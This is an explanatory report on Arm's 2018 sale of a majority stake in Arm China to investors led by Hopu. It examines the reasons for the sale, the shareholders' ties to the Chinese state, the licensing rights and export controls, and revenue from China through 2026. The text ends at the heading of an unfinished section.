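# Arm China's formation as a Chinese-majority joint venture in 2018

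## What did Arm sell in 2018, and why?

Arm China, formally Arm Technology (China) Co., Ltd., licenses the processor designs of the British company Arm to chip companies in China. Arm owned all of it until June 2018, when it sold 51% for $775.2 million to investors grouped around the Chinese private equity firm Hopu. The sale made the subsidiary a joint venture with a Chinese majority. Observers have since disagreed about whether Arm sold for commercial reasons or under pressure from the Chinese government.

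### Arm's business

Arm designs processors, the parts of a chip that carry out a program's instructions, but manufactures nothing. Its product is chip intellectual property (IP), which consists of reusable designs and instruction sets (the basic commands a processor can execute). Apple, Qualcomm, Huawei and many others pay to use this IP in their own chips. Arm compares its designs to recipes and its customers to chefs, according to *UK, Japan Companies Help China to Counter US's Tech Leverage* (Schrader, 2018), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute.

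Arm's customers pay a licence fee for the right to use a design, then a royalty on every chip they sell that uses it. In April to June 2018, Arm took $85 million in licence fees, $261 million in royalties and $35 million from software and services, according to SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report For the Three-month Period Ended June 30, 2018* (2018). Customers were shipping about 5.5 billion Arm-based chips a quarter, so the average royalty was about five cents per chip. Because customers spend several years developing a chip after licensing a design, a company like Arm can lose new customers for years before the loss affects its royalty income.

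SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought Arm in 2016 for $32 billion, according to Electronic Design's *Arm Divests Majority Stake in Chinese Operations for $775 Million* (2018). SoftBank still controls Arm, which Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Logs 17.7 Pct Net Profit Fall for April-June* (August 2026) describes as SoftBank's British chip designer unit.

### From memorandum to sale

The plan for a joint venture was more than a year old when Arm sold the majority stake in 2018. In January 2017 Arm and Hopu formed the Hou An Innovation Fund, whose backers included Chinese state investors. By 25 May 2017 Clarke (2017), in *Reports*, had relayed press reports that Arm and the fund had agreed to create a Chinese company for chip IP. According to the fuller version of the article, the two had signed a memorandum of understanding for a venture in Shenzhen. A week later, *China's ARM twist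 underlines strategic nature of tech* (Clarke, 2017) noted that the idea was odd because Arm already sold its designs in China through a wholly owned subsidiary and kept all the money after local tax, while a part-owned company would pass on only some of it.

Shenzhen's commerce bureau says Arm China changed its business registration on 26 December 2017 and began operating in April 2018. The city expected 2.5 billion yuan in tax and 50,000 jobs within five years, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *ARM* (2022). Arm China had 341 employees in June 2018, so the forecast presumably included jobs at chip companies that the city hoped to attract around it.

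At the end of April, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei broke the news that the venture, then called Arm mini China, had begun operating. It would handle all licensing and royalty business with Chinese customers and seek a listing on a Chinese stock exchange, according to a summary in CDRinfo's *SoftBank-owned Arm Takes Over Joint Venture's Operations in China* (2018). Nikkei gave the ownership as 51% Chinese and 49% Arm, which was premature. SoftBank's accounts treat Arm China as wholly owned until late June, so the company was operating as the future joint venture about two months before the shares changed hands.

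Arm signed the sale agreement on 4 June 2018. SoftBank Group's *Establishment of Joint Venture for China Business at Subsidiary Arm* (2018) announced the sale the next day but withheld the buyers' names at the request of "the relevant parties". The sale closed on 26 June. Arm also had to transfer its existing Chinese contracts to Arm China, a legal step called novation. That work delayed new deals, and Arm's licence income for the quarter fell 43% from a year earlier. SoftBank expected to conclude the delayed contracts later in the financial year.

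### The price and the accounts

The price of $775.2 million for 51% values the whole company at $1.52 billion. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised Arm on the sale, gives the same valuation.

TechNode (2021) later called this a "bargain price". China brought in about a fifth of Arm's revenue, and a fifth of the $32 billion that SoftBank had paid for Arm is $6.4 billion, about four times Arm China's $1.52 billion valuation. But this comparison exaggerates the discount, because Arm would still receive what SoftBank called a "significant proportion" of all revenue from Arm China's licensing of Arm's products. The $1.52 billion valuation covers only what Arm China keeps after paying Arm. SoftBank's announcement did not give the proportion, so an outsider in June 2018 could not tell whether the price was low.

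The sale also changed how SoftBank accounted for Arm China. A parent company adds all of a subsidiary's revenue and costs to its own because it controls the subsidiary. With 49%, SoftBank no longer had control, so it reclassified Arm China as an associate, a company that an investor can significantly influence but does not control. Under the equity method used for associates, the investor records only its share of the company's profit or loss, as a single item. Arm China's sales, wages and staff numbers were therefore removed from Arm's figures, though Arm still counted what Arm China paid for Arm's technology as sales. Some of Arm China's engineers and other staff also kept working for Arm's business elsewhere, and Arm now paid for that work as if it had hired a subcontractor.

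SoftBank booked a gain of ¥161,347 million on the change, according to SoftBank Group's *Recognition of Gain Relating to Loss of Control over Subsidiaries* (2018). At that quarter's average exchange rate, this is about $1.48 billion, nearly twice the price the buyers paid. Under international accounting rules, a parent that loses control of a subsidiary must revalue the shares it keeps at their current worth and count the increase as profit, so roughly half of the gain came from shares that Arm kept. The gain made up more than a fifth of SoftBank's operating income for the quarter, and without it Arm's segment would have shown a loss of about ¥16 billion.

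SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report For the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2019* (2019) revised the price to $845 million and the gain to ¥176,261 million, and its note on the sale gives no reason for either change. A price of $845 million for 51% values the whole company at about $137 million, or some ¥14.9 billion, more than before, and the gain rose by almost exactly that amount. The new price therefore looks like a real adjustment rather than a misprint, though most later accounts, including TechNode's, still quote $775 million.

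### The stated reasons

SoftBank explained the sale in one paragraph of its announcement, describing China as "valuable and distinctive from the rest of the world". China had produced around 20% of the revenue of Arm's chip IP business in the year to March 2018, and Arm estimated that its technology was in around 95% of advanced chips designed in China in 2017. SoftBank said a joint venture that licensed Arm's technology and developed it locally would expand Arm's opportunities there.

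These numbers show why China mattered to Arm, but not why Arm had to give up the majority. The 95% is Arm's own estimate, and SoftBank did not define "advanced", but if the figure is roughly right, the wholly owned subsidiary had been doing very well. *Arm Transfers Microprocessor Technology to Chinese JV* (Dahad, 2018) reports that some people in the electronics industry said privately that Arm could have carried on as before.

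Arm explained its reasons more fully than its owner did. It told Dahad in a statement that Chinese organisations prefer technology "fully developed by Chinese companies" and that it needed a Chinese partner to develop such products. Rene Haas, who ran Arm's IP products group, had told Nikkei in 2017 that the venture would work in areas that "a Western company might not be able to do", including products with a security clearance so high that China would want them only inside the country. Schrader understood the potential buyers to be China's security services and military. In June 2018 Haas told the Wall Street Journal that China wanted an "indigenous and controllable local supply base" and that a joint venture would put Arm in the best position to profit, as quoted in China Economic Review's *British chip maker to sell majority stake in China business*.

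Chinese customers' preference for a Chinese supplier is a more convincing reason than SoftBank's. Some would buy only from a Chinese company, and Arm expected more to do the same. Others feared losing access to foreign technology altogether, and a source close to the plans told Nikkei that a Chinese licensor would reassure them. Washington greatly increased that fear in April 2018 by barring the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American components, but the ban cannot have prompted the plan, because the memorandum came eleven months earlier.

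Riemenschneider (2018), in *Control of arm's China business transferred to Chinese investors*, suggested that SoftBank may also have wanted to reduce its $147 billion of debt, which a quick stock market listing of the venture might help it do. The sale price was about 0.5% of that debt, so although debt may have made SoftBank more willing to agree, it does not explain the Chinese majority well.

### Did Beijing press Arm to sell?

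Official evidence of Chinese pressure on foreign companies in general is easy to find. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published the findings of an investigation into Chinese technology policy. The practices it judged unreasonable or discriminatory included China's use of foreign ownership restrictions, such as joint-venture requirements, according to a document held by the National Security Archive. The European Union began a case at the World Trade Organization around the start of June. *Arm Sells Stake in China JV as EU Warns of Unfair Practice* (Dahad, 2018) linked the case to Arm's transfer of technology to the venture, although the complaint itself was against Chinese legislation. China later removed some of the disputed provisions from its rules on technology imports, which apply to almost every cross-border technology deal regardless of what the contract says, according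 to Clifford Chance's *The US-China Trade War and Liberalisation of China's Technology Transfer Rules* (2019).

None of this evidence is about a demand made of Arm. Arm had also licensed its designs in China for years through a wholly owned company, which makes it less likely that the law simply required the sale.

The claim that Beijing forced the sale comes from commentators. In May 2018 Clarke, in *Control of ARM's China business passes to JV*, wrote that the venture "seems" to be a condition of taking part in China's chip industry and winning certain government contracts. He added that China had "probably" given Arm a choice about how to take less money out of the country. Five years later, in *Arm IPO filing reveals depth of Chinese risk*, Clarke (2023) wrote that Arm had acted "presumably under pressure" from the Chinese government. Clarke is a journalist who had followed the story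 from the start, and his guesses are reasonable and worded as guesses. Others saw a business decision. Randall, in *Arm mini China*, a consultant's commentary also from May 2018, thought that Arm had "read the tea leaves" and moved to secure its long-term place in China.

Microsoft, Cisco, Western Digital and Qualcomm had also set up Chinese ventures with local majorities, Tan (2018) noted in *ARM Holdings Sells Majority Stake in China Chip Unit*, an article for the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Tan wrote that foreign companies do this to gain access to the market, and because a local controlling shareholder eases Beijing's worries about sensitive technology. Since such different companies chose the same structure, conditions in China very likely pushed them towards it, though the pattern cannot show whether they were following instructions or responding to incentives.

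Huaxintong, Qualcomm's venture with the province of Guizhou, is also an imperfect precedent. It was a new company for server chips, and it licensed Arm's architecture in 2016 (Arm, 2016). Arm, by contrast, put its existing licensing business for the whole of China into its joint venture. The earlier cases help explain why Arm accepted a local majority, but they do much less to explain why it handed over so much of its business on those terms.

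The public evidence indicates that Chinese policy was a cause of the sale, and Arm's executives came close to saying so. It has not been proven that Beijing directly ordered the sale.

### Did any government review the sale?

No record of a British review of the 2018 sale has surfaced. The government had considered Arm's ownership in 2016, when SoftBank bought the company. James (2016), then a business minister, told Parliament in *ARM* that the takeover "does not undermine the UK's national security". That answer was about a Japanese company buying all of Arm and has no bearing on Chinese investors in its subsidiary.

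No American review has come to light either, and the law offered no obvious basis for one. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and Arm China was a Chinese company with a British parent. Congress was then rewriting the committee's powers. The 2017 bills would have let it review an American "critical technology company" contributing IP and support to a foreign partner, for instance through a joint venture, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains. A Senate draft of 11 May 2018, less than four weeks before Arm signed, dropped that clause and turned to export controls, according to Covington's *CFIUS Developments* (2018). The clause would probably not have covered the sale anyway, because it applied to American companies and Arm is British.

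It is unclear whether Chinese authorities reviewed the sale. SoftBank made completion subject to "customary filings and registrations and other customary conditions", but did not say which authorities were involved. These could have included a filing with the Chinese competition authority. The only official step on record is the change of business registration in Shenzhen in December 2017, before the sale was signed.

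## Who bought the 51% stake, and how close were they to the Chinese state?

According to press reports, Chinese state funds helped finance the purchase of the 51% stake in Arm China, but they invested through a fund that Hopu, a private firm, managed together with Arm. The size of the state's contribution and the rights that came with it are not public.

SoftBank Group said that Arm was selling to entities "representing certain financial investors and certain of Arm's ecosystem partners". Ecosystem partners are companies that build products around Arm's designs. SoftBank did not name the entities that signed, which were therefore vehicles for other investors.

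"A source close to the deal" told Reuters (2018) that the Hou An Innovation Fund led the buyers' consortium, which would be the controlling shareholder. *SoftBank to Exit Arm China to Hou An Innovation Fund-led Consortium* (Inagaki, Massoudi and Ram, 2018) also named the fund as leader. Arm's later filings confirm that Hopu is the largest Chinese shareholder, though they name the management company rather than this fund.

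### The shareholders, then and now

The fullest list of Arm China's shareholders is in *At The End Of The Battle Between Anmou Science And Technology Palace* (Zhong, 2022), an article for the Chinese outlet PinWan. (Anmou is Arm China's Chinese name.) It still includes Arm, although Arm had transferred its stake in March 2022 to Acetone, a company SoftBank controls. The last column is partly inference.

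| Shareholder in 2022 | Share | Whose stake it probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Limited | 47.3285% | Arm, later Acetone |
| Amber Leading (Hong Kong) | 36.0000% | Hopu and its investors |
| Anchuang Growth | 13.3008% | Ecosystem partners, through a mainland fund |
| Arm Ecosystem Holdings (Hong Kong) | 1.6983% | Ecosystem partners, through Hong Kong |
| TL1016 Technology | 1.2000% | Unclear |
| Anmou Investment | 0.4715% | Unclear |

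Amber Leading is almost certainly Hopu's vehicle, because no other holding is close to the size that Arm reports for Hopu. Zhong quotes a letter in which SoftBank's lawyers call Anchuang Growth the "EP domestic fund", where EP presumably stands for ecosystem partner. If so, the 51% consisted of 36% for the financial investors and 15% for the ecosystem partners. If everyone paid the same price per share, the financial investors paid about $547 million of the $775.2 million and the ecosystem partners about $228 million. The partner companies remain unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were state-owned.

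In the list, Arm's 47.3285% and the two small "unclear" holdings add up to exactly 49%, so Arm probably gave up about 1.7 percentage points of its original 49% to those two vehicles. Zhong does not say when or why.

Arm's annual report for the year to March 2025 put Acetone's stake at about 48%, Hopu's indirect stake at about 35% and that of other Chinese parties at about 17%. Arm (2026) gave Acetone's stake as 48.2% in its report for the quarter to June 2026. Compared with the 2022 list, SoftBank's side has gained about 0.9 points, Hopu has lost roughly as much, and the other stakes are unchanged. A small transfer from Hopu to SoftBank would explain this, but that is inferred from the percentages and no such transaction is documented.

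Arm itself keeps a 10% non-voting interest in Acetone, which amounts to about 4.8% of Arm China.

No shareholder has a majority under this split. Acetone is the largest, and it and Hopu together hold about 83%. Hopu could outvote Acetone only with the support of nearly all the other Chinese holders. "Chinese-majority" therefore accurately describes who owns the shares, but it does not mean that the Chinese shareholders vote as a bloc.

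### The Hou An Innovation Fund

Arm and Hopu launched the HOPU-ARM Innovation Fund in Beijing on 9 February 2017, according to Arm (2017). AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, reported that the fund was based in Shenzhen and would invest in chips, connected devices, cloud infrastructure, artificial intelligence and virtual reality. Global Venturing reported that a notice on the website of China's science ministry gave a target of $800 million. eeNews Europe pointed out at the time that Arm had not disclosed the fund's size or whether Arm had invested any of its own money.

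Arm China was an odd purchase for this fund. Arm had said the fund would invest in "emerging technology companies and startups", but Arm China was an established business with most of the country's chip designers as customers. Paying $547 million for it would also have used up two thirds of the fund's target. Hopu may well have brought in money from elsewhere, since it was managing $6.9 billion across three dollar funds by early 2017. If it did, the published list of Hou An's backers does not fully show who financed the purchase.

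Arm was also on both sides of the sale, as the seller and as joint manager of the fund that was the lead buyer. It wanted a high price for itself but was supposed to look after the fund's investors, who wanted a low one. SoftBank's announcement did not mention Arm's role in the fund or how the two companies dealt with the conflict. The conflict is another reason not to treat the price as a reliable guide to what Arm China was worth.

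SoftBank's accounts suggest that Arm could not have used its position in the fund to keep control of Arm China. SoftBank removed Arm China from its subsidiaries, which would have been hard to justify if Arm could direct the buyers' votes. AVCJ reported that Arm contributed its industry contacts and Hopu its investment experience, so Arm's role was probably closer to finding and judging companies than to voting shares.

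### Who put money into the fund

Reuters, citing the science ministry, listed the fund's backers as Hopu itself, Temasek Holdings and three Chinese state-owned entities, China Investment Corporation, the Silk Road Fund and Shum Yip Group.

China Investment Corporation is the country's sovereign wealth fund and invests part of the foreign exchange reserves for the central government. It is presumably the "leading Chinese sovereign wealth fund" that Arm mentioned but did not name when it launched Hou An. The central government also owns the Silk Road Fund, which it set up in 2014 to invest along the trade routes of its Belt and Road programme. The fund's capital came from the foreign exchange reserves, China Investment Corporation and two state policy banks.

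Shum Yip is a property developer and conglomerate owned by the Shenzhen city government, according to *Wealth Fund Capital Backs Hou An Innovation Fund* (2017), a notice from SWFI, a firm that tracks sovereign investors. The city had a second interest in the deal because it was counting on tax revenue and jobs from Arm China, which has its headquarters in Shenzhen.

Temasek is also a state investor, but it is owned by Singapore's government. It had backed Hopu from the start, as had Goldman Sachs, and its investment in the fund is not evidence of a link to Beijing.

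Arm had publicized the sovereign wealth money in 2017, and the ministry had published the names. In 2018, however, SoftBank did not disclose which investors had joined this purchase or how much each had paid.

### Hopu and Fang Fenglei

Hopu is a private company, but its founder, Fang Fenglei, made his career in the state financial system. He began in the trade bureau of Henan province, where he became friends with Wang Qishan, a future vice-president of China. Fang persuaded Wang to set up China International Capital Corporation, an investment bank founded with Morgan Stanley in 1995, and became its deputy chief executive. He later ran the investment banking arm of the state-owned Bank of China and chaired Goldman Sachs' Chinese securities venture. He founded Hopu in 2007 with Richard Ong, another Goldman banker, and Dominic Ho, a former head of KPMG in China.

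Hopu's first fund raised $2.5 billion. Its two largest investments were shares in Bank of China and China Construction Bank, bought from Royal Bank of Scotland and Bank of America. Critics said this was hardly private equity, which usually means buying companies and improving them. In 2017 Hopu also joined Bank of China and several private investors in buying the warehouse company GLP for $11.6 billion. Before the Arm deal, Hopu had therefore already bought Chinese shares from foreign owners and invested alongside state money.

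Hopu's history was also rather unstable for a supposed arm of the state. Its founders wound down the first fund in 2010, Ong left to start his own firm, and Fang returned with a second fund only in 2013. eeNews Europe mentioned this history in 2017 and described Fang as "considered well-connected to China's ruling elite". Such connections help a financier find deals and get them approved. They would also make it easier for officials to convey their wishes to him, but no public evidence shows that officials gave Hopu instructions about Arm China.

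### Money, management and votes

An investor in a private equity fund usually has no vote in the companies the fund buys. Most such funds are partnerships in which the investors, called limited partners, commit money and receive most of the profit. A general partner, normally a company belonging to the management firm, chooses the investments, decides when to sell them and votes the shares. The fund often buys through a holding company, such as Amber Leading, which then appears as the shareholder.

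Global Venturing described the state-owned funds in Hou An as limited partners. If that is right, China Investment Corporation stood to profit when Arm China did well, but Hopu, perhaps together with Arm, decided how Hou An voted.

This distinction mattered at Arm China. In 2018, a Chinese citizen named Man Kun owned the general partner of Anchuang Growth, the partnership with 13.3%. The general partner later passed to a company owned by Allen Wu, then Arm China's chief executive. According to Zhong, SoftBank's lawyers wrote to the limited partners that the transfer was invalid. The transfer didn't move the limited partners' money, but it was worth disputing because whoever controlled the general partner could claim the votes.

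Limited partners can still have influence. Large ones often negotiate a seat on an advisory committee, extra information or the right to invest directly alongside the fund, and Hou An's partnership agreement is not public. A manager also has to raise its next fund, so it has good reason to keep a sovereign wealth fund happy even if no clause requires it. The manager's ownership can also change. In 2018 Fang gave a large stake in Hopu to Zhang Hongli, a former vice-president of the state-owned bank ICBC, and in 2021 Zhang and Hopu's chief executive tried to take over the firm. Fang reached a settlement with the chief executive in 2023. If the takeover had succeeded, different people would have directed Hopu's votes in Arm China, but Arm China's list of shareholders would have stayed the same.

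The known links show that the Chinese state had a financial interest in the fund that reportedly led the purchase and had ways to make its views known, but not that it controlled 51% of the votes, or even 36%. Showing such control would require the partnership agreement, or a case in which Hopu voted against its own commercial interest and in line with official policy.

### Did the state money matter?

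The state backers attracted little criticism in 2018. Reuters listed them without comment, and most concerns at the time were about Arm's technology and the loss of its majority stake in the Chinese business. It is hard to find an explicit warning from that year that Beijing would steer Arm China through the fund's investors.

The argument appeared later in a milder form, when The Wire China quoted Woz Ahmed, a consultant at Chilli Ventures, in 2023. He thought local investors would have suited the Chinese government because they made Arm China more likely to invest in the local market and support Beijing's semiconductor plans. This is plausible even if nobody gave the investors orders, because investors that own other Chinese technology companies, as Hou An was set up to do, would gain from a stronger Chinese chip industry.

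There is a good case that Hopu behaved as an ordinary financial investor. Private equity firms profit by reselling what they buy, and the plan to list Arm China offered an obvious way to do so. Hopu also sided with Arm when Arm wanted to remove Wu, who liked to present Arm China as an independent champion of the national chip industry. An investor whose main aim was to free Arm China from foreign influence would have had reason to support him. SoftBank Group's *Arm China Majority Shareholders Announce the Company’s Corporate Governance Issue Has Been Resolved*, which announced the outcome of the dispute in 2022, was a joint statement from Arm, Hopu and SoftBank.

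This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because Beijing may not have wanted Wu to win either. The dispute was holding up a company that much of China's chip industry depended on, and the company could not go public until it ended. Hopu's choice served its own interests, Arm's and quite possibly the government's, so it cannot show whose interests Hopu would put first if they conflicted.

The same dispute also showed that the Shenzhen authorities had power over Arm China that did not depend on shareholdings, including Shum Yip's investment in the fund. The board had to register its choice of a new general manager and legal representative with them, and the shareholders declared the matter resolved only after the city had accepted that choice.

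## What Arm technology can Arm China license, and what did the deal hand over?

Arm China has exclusive rights to license certain Arm designs to Chinese customers, but Arm still owns the designs. The deal also left Arm China with some of Arm's design files and with engineers who understood them. The licensing rights come from the companies' intellectual property license agreement (IPLA). Arm describes the agreement's main terms in its filings to American regulators.

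### From sublicense to finished chip

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to make a security camera chip with an Arm processor. It buys a sublicense, which Arm China grants under the rights it holds from Arm. Arm generally licenses its IP for specific applications, for a limited or unlimited time, and delivers it electronically, according to its *Form 6-K* (2026) for the quarter to June 2026. A sublicense presumably works in much the same way.

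The company receives files that describe the processor's circuits in code. Its engineers combine the processor with their own circuits, for example to clean up the camera's images, and send the complete design to a factory.

The company pays its licence fee and royalties to Arm China, which keeps part of the money and passes the rest to Arm. Arm does not disclose the split in its accounts, so the figures in this example are invented. If the licence fee is $2 million and the company sells 50 million chips at a royalty of five cents each, it pays Arm China $4.5 million. If Arm's share is 80%, Arm receives $3.6 million and Arm China keeps $900,000. At 60%, Arm receives $2.7 million and Arm China keeps $1.8 million.

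Arm recorded $791 million of revenue from Arm China in the year to March 2026, up from $670 million a year earlier, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). That was 16% of Arm's revenue, the same percentage that Arm gives for its largest customer, which it does not name. Arm's *Form F-1* (2023), the prospectus for its stock market listing, called Arm China its "single largest customer".

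Arm also paid Arm China $63 million in the year to March 2026, mostly for staff. Some Chinese customers' contracts stayed with Arm in 2018, and Arm owed Arm China a share of the money it collected under those contracts.

Arm uses financial information from Arm China to calculate what it is owed. The IPLA gives Arm the right to audit Arm China's activities, according to Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report for American investors. Arm needs that right because it has had trouble obtaining both the information and the payments. Chinese limits on moving money out of the country have also affected when Arm receives its revenue.

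Arm must also cover the Shanghai company's costs if another business sues it for patent infringement over Arm's design. Arm has given Arm China the same protection, known as an indemnity.

### What Arm China may design itself

Under the IPLA, Arm China may not develop microprocessor cores, which carry out a processor's instructions and are central to Arm's business. It needs Arm's consent to develop derivative products, which build on Arm's IP. It may develop anything else independently, even if it competes with Arm.

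Arm China has used this freedom mainly to design components that sit beside the processor core on a chip. Its best-known products are the Zhouyi neural processing units, which speed up AI calculations such as recognising a face in a video. It also offers designs for security and image and video processing. The Shanghai company could therefore license its main processor from Arm's catalogue and its AI accelerator from Arm China's.

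Arm appears to have made an exception to the ban on cores for Star-MC1, a small processor that Arm China developed for embedded devices. Star-MC1 uses Arm's Armv8-M instruction set, and Arm included support for it in its own programming library for small processors. Arm therefore evidently knew about the product and had probably agreed to it. If so, Arm can waive the ban when a Chinese-designed core suits Arm.

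These products partly fulfil SoftBank's 2018 promise that the venture would develop technology locally. But Arm warns investors that Arm China could "divert customer interest" from Arm's products to its own. Arm China has an incentive to do this, because it must share the revenue from Arm's designs but can presumably keep more of the revenue from its own. Arm's accounts do not show how much Arm China earns from its own products.

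### Did Arm transfer its technology?

In June 2018, Dahad wrote in the trade publication EE Times that Arm had "transferred its IP" to the joint venture in May. That phrase could mean several things, with very different consequences.

| What Arm might have transferred | Did Arm China get it? |
|---|---|
| Ownership of Arm's designs | No. Arm still owns them and licenses them to Arm China. |
| The right to license the designs in China | Yes, with exclusive rights over certain IP. |
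| Design files | Some. Arm China holds or can access "certain material IP". |
| Engineers' know-how | Yes, through the staff who worked there. |

Arm played down the change in 2018. A fuller copy of Dahad's article, EE Times' *ARM Offloads Chinese Joint Venture Stake* (2018), reports that Arm's Rene Haas told the Financial Times that Chinese partners were using "the very same technology" as before and that the biggest change for them was signing a Chinese contract instead of a British one. His account fits the later filings. For the Shanghai company, the sale changed the supplier's name and owners much more than the product.

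For Arm, the exclusive right was a large concession. A company that owns its technology can normally replace a poor distributor, but Arm earns "substantially all" of its Chinese revenue through the IPLA and says it would find this revenue hard to replace. In its filings, Arm discusses the possibility of licensing IP to Chinese customers outside the IPLA, but warns that doing so could damage its relationship with Arm China.

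The design files are a more direct security concern. Chinese chip companies already held files for the processors they had licensed before the sale, but Arm China keeps material IP and customer data together on its own computer systems. It has a contractual duty to protect them, and Arm can check how well it does so only through its audit rights and other protections in the IPLA. Arm lists theft, loss and misuse as risks. Companies list such risks to protect themselves legally, so the warning isn't evidence that anyone has stolen anything.

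Know-how is harder to control by contract than files. An engineer who has spent years adapting Arm processors for customers knows which designs work well and why, and can use much of that experience in another job. But Arm China's staff already had this knowledge before the sale, when Arm owned the whole company. Nothing suggests that the sale itself gave them Arm's secrets, but it did end Arm's power to decide what they would work on next.

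Arm has continued to use engineers in China since then, although it has moved some of the work. In December 2023 it laid off more than 70 software engineers there and planned to move some of the jobs abroad (Lee and King, 2023, *Arm lays off over 70 software engineers in China*). In the quarter to June 2026 it paid $6.8 million to end an agreement under which Arm China provided outsourced services, but its costs under a separate arrangement for sharing services with Arm China rose to $17.2 million, from $13.9 million in the same quarter of 2025.

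"Transferred its IP" is therefore misleading if it suggests that Arm gave away its designs. But the critics were partly right, because it is much easier to take back a right to license through a contract than to take back files or experience.

Some observers in 2018 thought China would benefit mainly from easier access to Arm's technology. Electronic Design wrote that the venture could make Arm's IP easier for Chinese developers to obtain and help Beijing rely less on foreign chips. It could plausibly reduce reliance on foreign chips, but a Chinese company that replaces an imported chip with its own Arm-based one still depends on a foreign design.

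### The European Union's case

Dahad linked Arm's transfer to the European Union's case against China at the World Trade Organization, which began on 1 June 2018, four days before SoftBank announced the sale. But the formal request that opened the case, the European Union's *China* (2018), does not mention Arm or any other company. It lists 17 Chinese laws, regulations and policy documents, some of them decades old, and objects to how they treat foreign owners of technology in general.

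The EU did complain about something similar to Arm's situation. European companies had to grant Chinese entities ownership of their technology or the right to use it, according to a statement quoted in DW's *The EU's other trade dispute* (2018). In a 2018 survey by the European Chamber, which represents European businesses in China, 19% of companies felt compelled to transfer technology to keep their access to the market, as did over 30% in certain sensitive industries. Such pressure was common enough to make Arm a plausible example, but the EU's case contains no evidence about Arm. When the EU widened the case in December 2018, it still targeted Chinese policy, according to its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

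The case is more useful for what it reveals about the law under which Arm licensed its technology. The European Union objected to these rules in particular:

- A foreign company had to register its contract for bringing technology into China and give the authorities a copy.
- The foreign company had to compensate its Chinese licensee if use of the technology infringed someone else's rights.
- Any improvement to the technology belonged to whoever made it.
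- The contract could not stop the Chinese side from improving the technology or using the improved version.
- For joint ventures, a technology agreement could generally last no more than ten years, and the Chinese side could keep using the technology afterwards.

Arm's indemnities in the IPLA match the rule on compensation, although such promises are also common in ordinary licences. Arm's right to refuse consent for derivative products seems to conflict with the ban on clauses that prevent improvements. If the 2018 agreement contained the restriction Arm describes today, Arm might have struggled to enforce it in a Chinese court at the time.

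China had removed some of the disputed provisions by 2019, which probably strengthened Arm's position. The European Union's case may therefore have helped Arm, even though it was not about Arm.

### Export controls

Arm China can offer its customers only the technology that Arm may legally send to China. American and British export controls require a licence for processors above certain performance thresholds. The main example is Neoverse V, Arm's most powerful line of processor designs for data centres. Even with the exclusive rights in the IPLA, Arm needs export licences to deliver these designs to customers in China.

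Such licences are hard to obtain, and governments set no fixed time for a decision. A chip company about to spend years on a product cannot easily wait for a decision that may be a refusal. Arm therefore offers Chinese customers other cores that stay below the thresholds and, in its words, "still present a compelling solution". Arm does not name these cores, but the obvious candidate for data centres is Neoverse N, a less powerful line for similar equipment. This is an inference.

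Arm said in 2025 and 2026 that being unable to sell its most advanced processors in China had not materially affected its business. This is believable because most Chinese customers make chips for phones, cameras and other devices that do not need a data-centre processor. The limit matters much more to Chinese companies building servers or AI systems.

Arm China still depends on Arm, even though it became majority Chinese-owned in 2018. It can keep selling the designs it already has, but it is not allowed to develop new microprocessor cores on its own, and it can receive Arm's newest ones only if the British and US governments allow the export. Governments can also put individual Chinese companies on restricted lists, which can prevent Arm from doing business with them directly or through Arm China.

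### Revenue from China since 2018

The joint venture was meant to expand Arm's opportunities in China, which produced about 20% of the revenue from Arm's chip IP business at the time of the sale. The figures below for the years ending March 2021 through March 2025 come from Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (FRA:O9T)* (2026), a financial data page, and those for 2026 come from Arm's annual report.

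| Year to March | Revenue from China | Arm's total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $428 million | $2.03 billion | 21% |
| 2022 | $476 million | $2.70 billion | 18% |
| 2023 | $657 million | $2.68 billion | 25% |
| 2024 | $697 million | $3.23 billion | 22% |
| 2025 | $749 million | $4.01 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $874 million | $4.92 billion | 18% |

Arm's Chinese revenue doubled in five years, but its total revenue grew faster, so China's share ended slightly below its 2018 level. Arm assigns revenue to the country where a customer has its headquarters, so royalties on an American company's chip count as American revenue even when the chip is in a Chinese phone.

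The Chinese figures look weaker than they are for two reasons. First, a subsidiary of SoftBank, Arm's parent, accounted for $704 million of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2026, up from $145 million the year before. Without that money, China's share would have been about 21%. Second, Arm counts only its part of what Arm China collects, whereas in 2018 it owned the Chinese business and counted everything. Chinese customers' spending on Arm technology has therefore probably grown by more than Arm's accounts show.

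Arm's revenue from China fell to $200 million in the most recent quarter, April to June 2026, from $209 million in the same quarter of 2025, while its total revenue rose by 22%. One quarter is weak evidence, because a few large licences can change the result.

The joint venture has kept Arm in a growing market, but the figures do not show that it opened up new opportunities. China is about as important to Arm as it was before the sale. Arm might have lost customers if it had remained the sole owner, but nobody can measure how much it would have lost in sales. Whatever the benefit, Arm gave up part of the revenue from every sublicense in exchange.

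### The AGI CPU

In March 2026 Arm introduced the AGI CPU, a processor it sells as a finished chip. Selling finished chips is a departure from the business Arm China was set up to run. A customer who buys a finished chip does not need a licence to design one, and Arm describes the IPLA as an agreement about sublicensing IP, so Arm could probably sell the chip to Chinese customers directly. Its accounts do not show whether it does so or sells through Arm China.

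Arm earned $200 million from companies based in China in the quarter to June 2026, of which $189.4 million came from Arm China under the IPLA. All other revenue from China, including any AGI CPUs that Arm sold directly, came to about $11 million, so direct sales of the chip were small at most. The equivalent figure a year earlier, before Arm had launched the chip, was $8 million. These figures exclude orders that Arm had yet to deliver.

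Export controls could restrict the AGI CPU whichever company sells it. If Arm sells large numbers of the chip directly, that may also create a conflict with Arm China, whose customers would be competing with Arm's own chip.

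## Who controls Arm China, and how has that control been tested?

No single shareholder controls Arm China. SoftBank and Hopu together have enough votes to choose its management, but between 2020 and 2022 those votes were not enough to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. He stayed for almost two years after the board voted him out, because he held the company's seal and was its registered legal representative.

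### What Arm gave up with its majority

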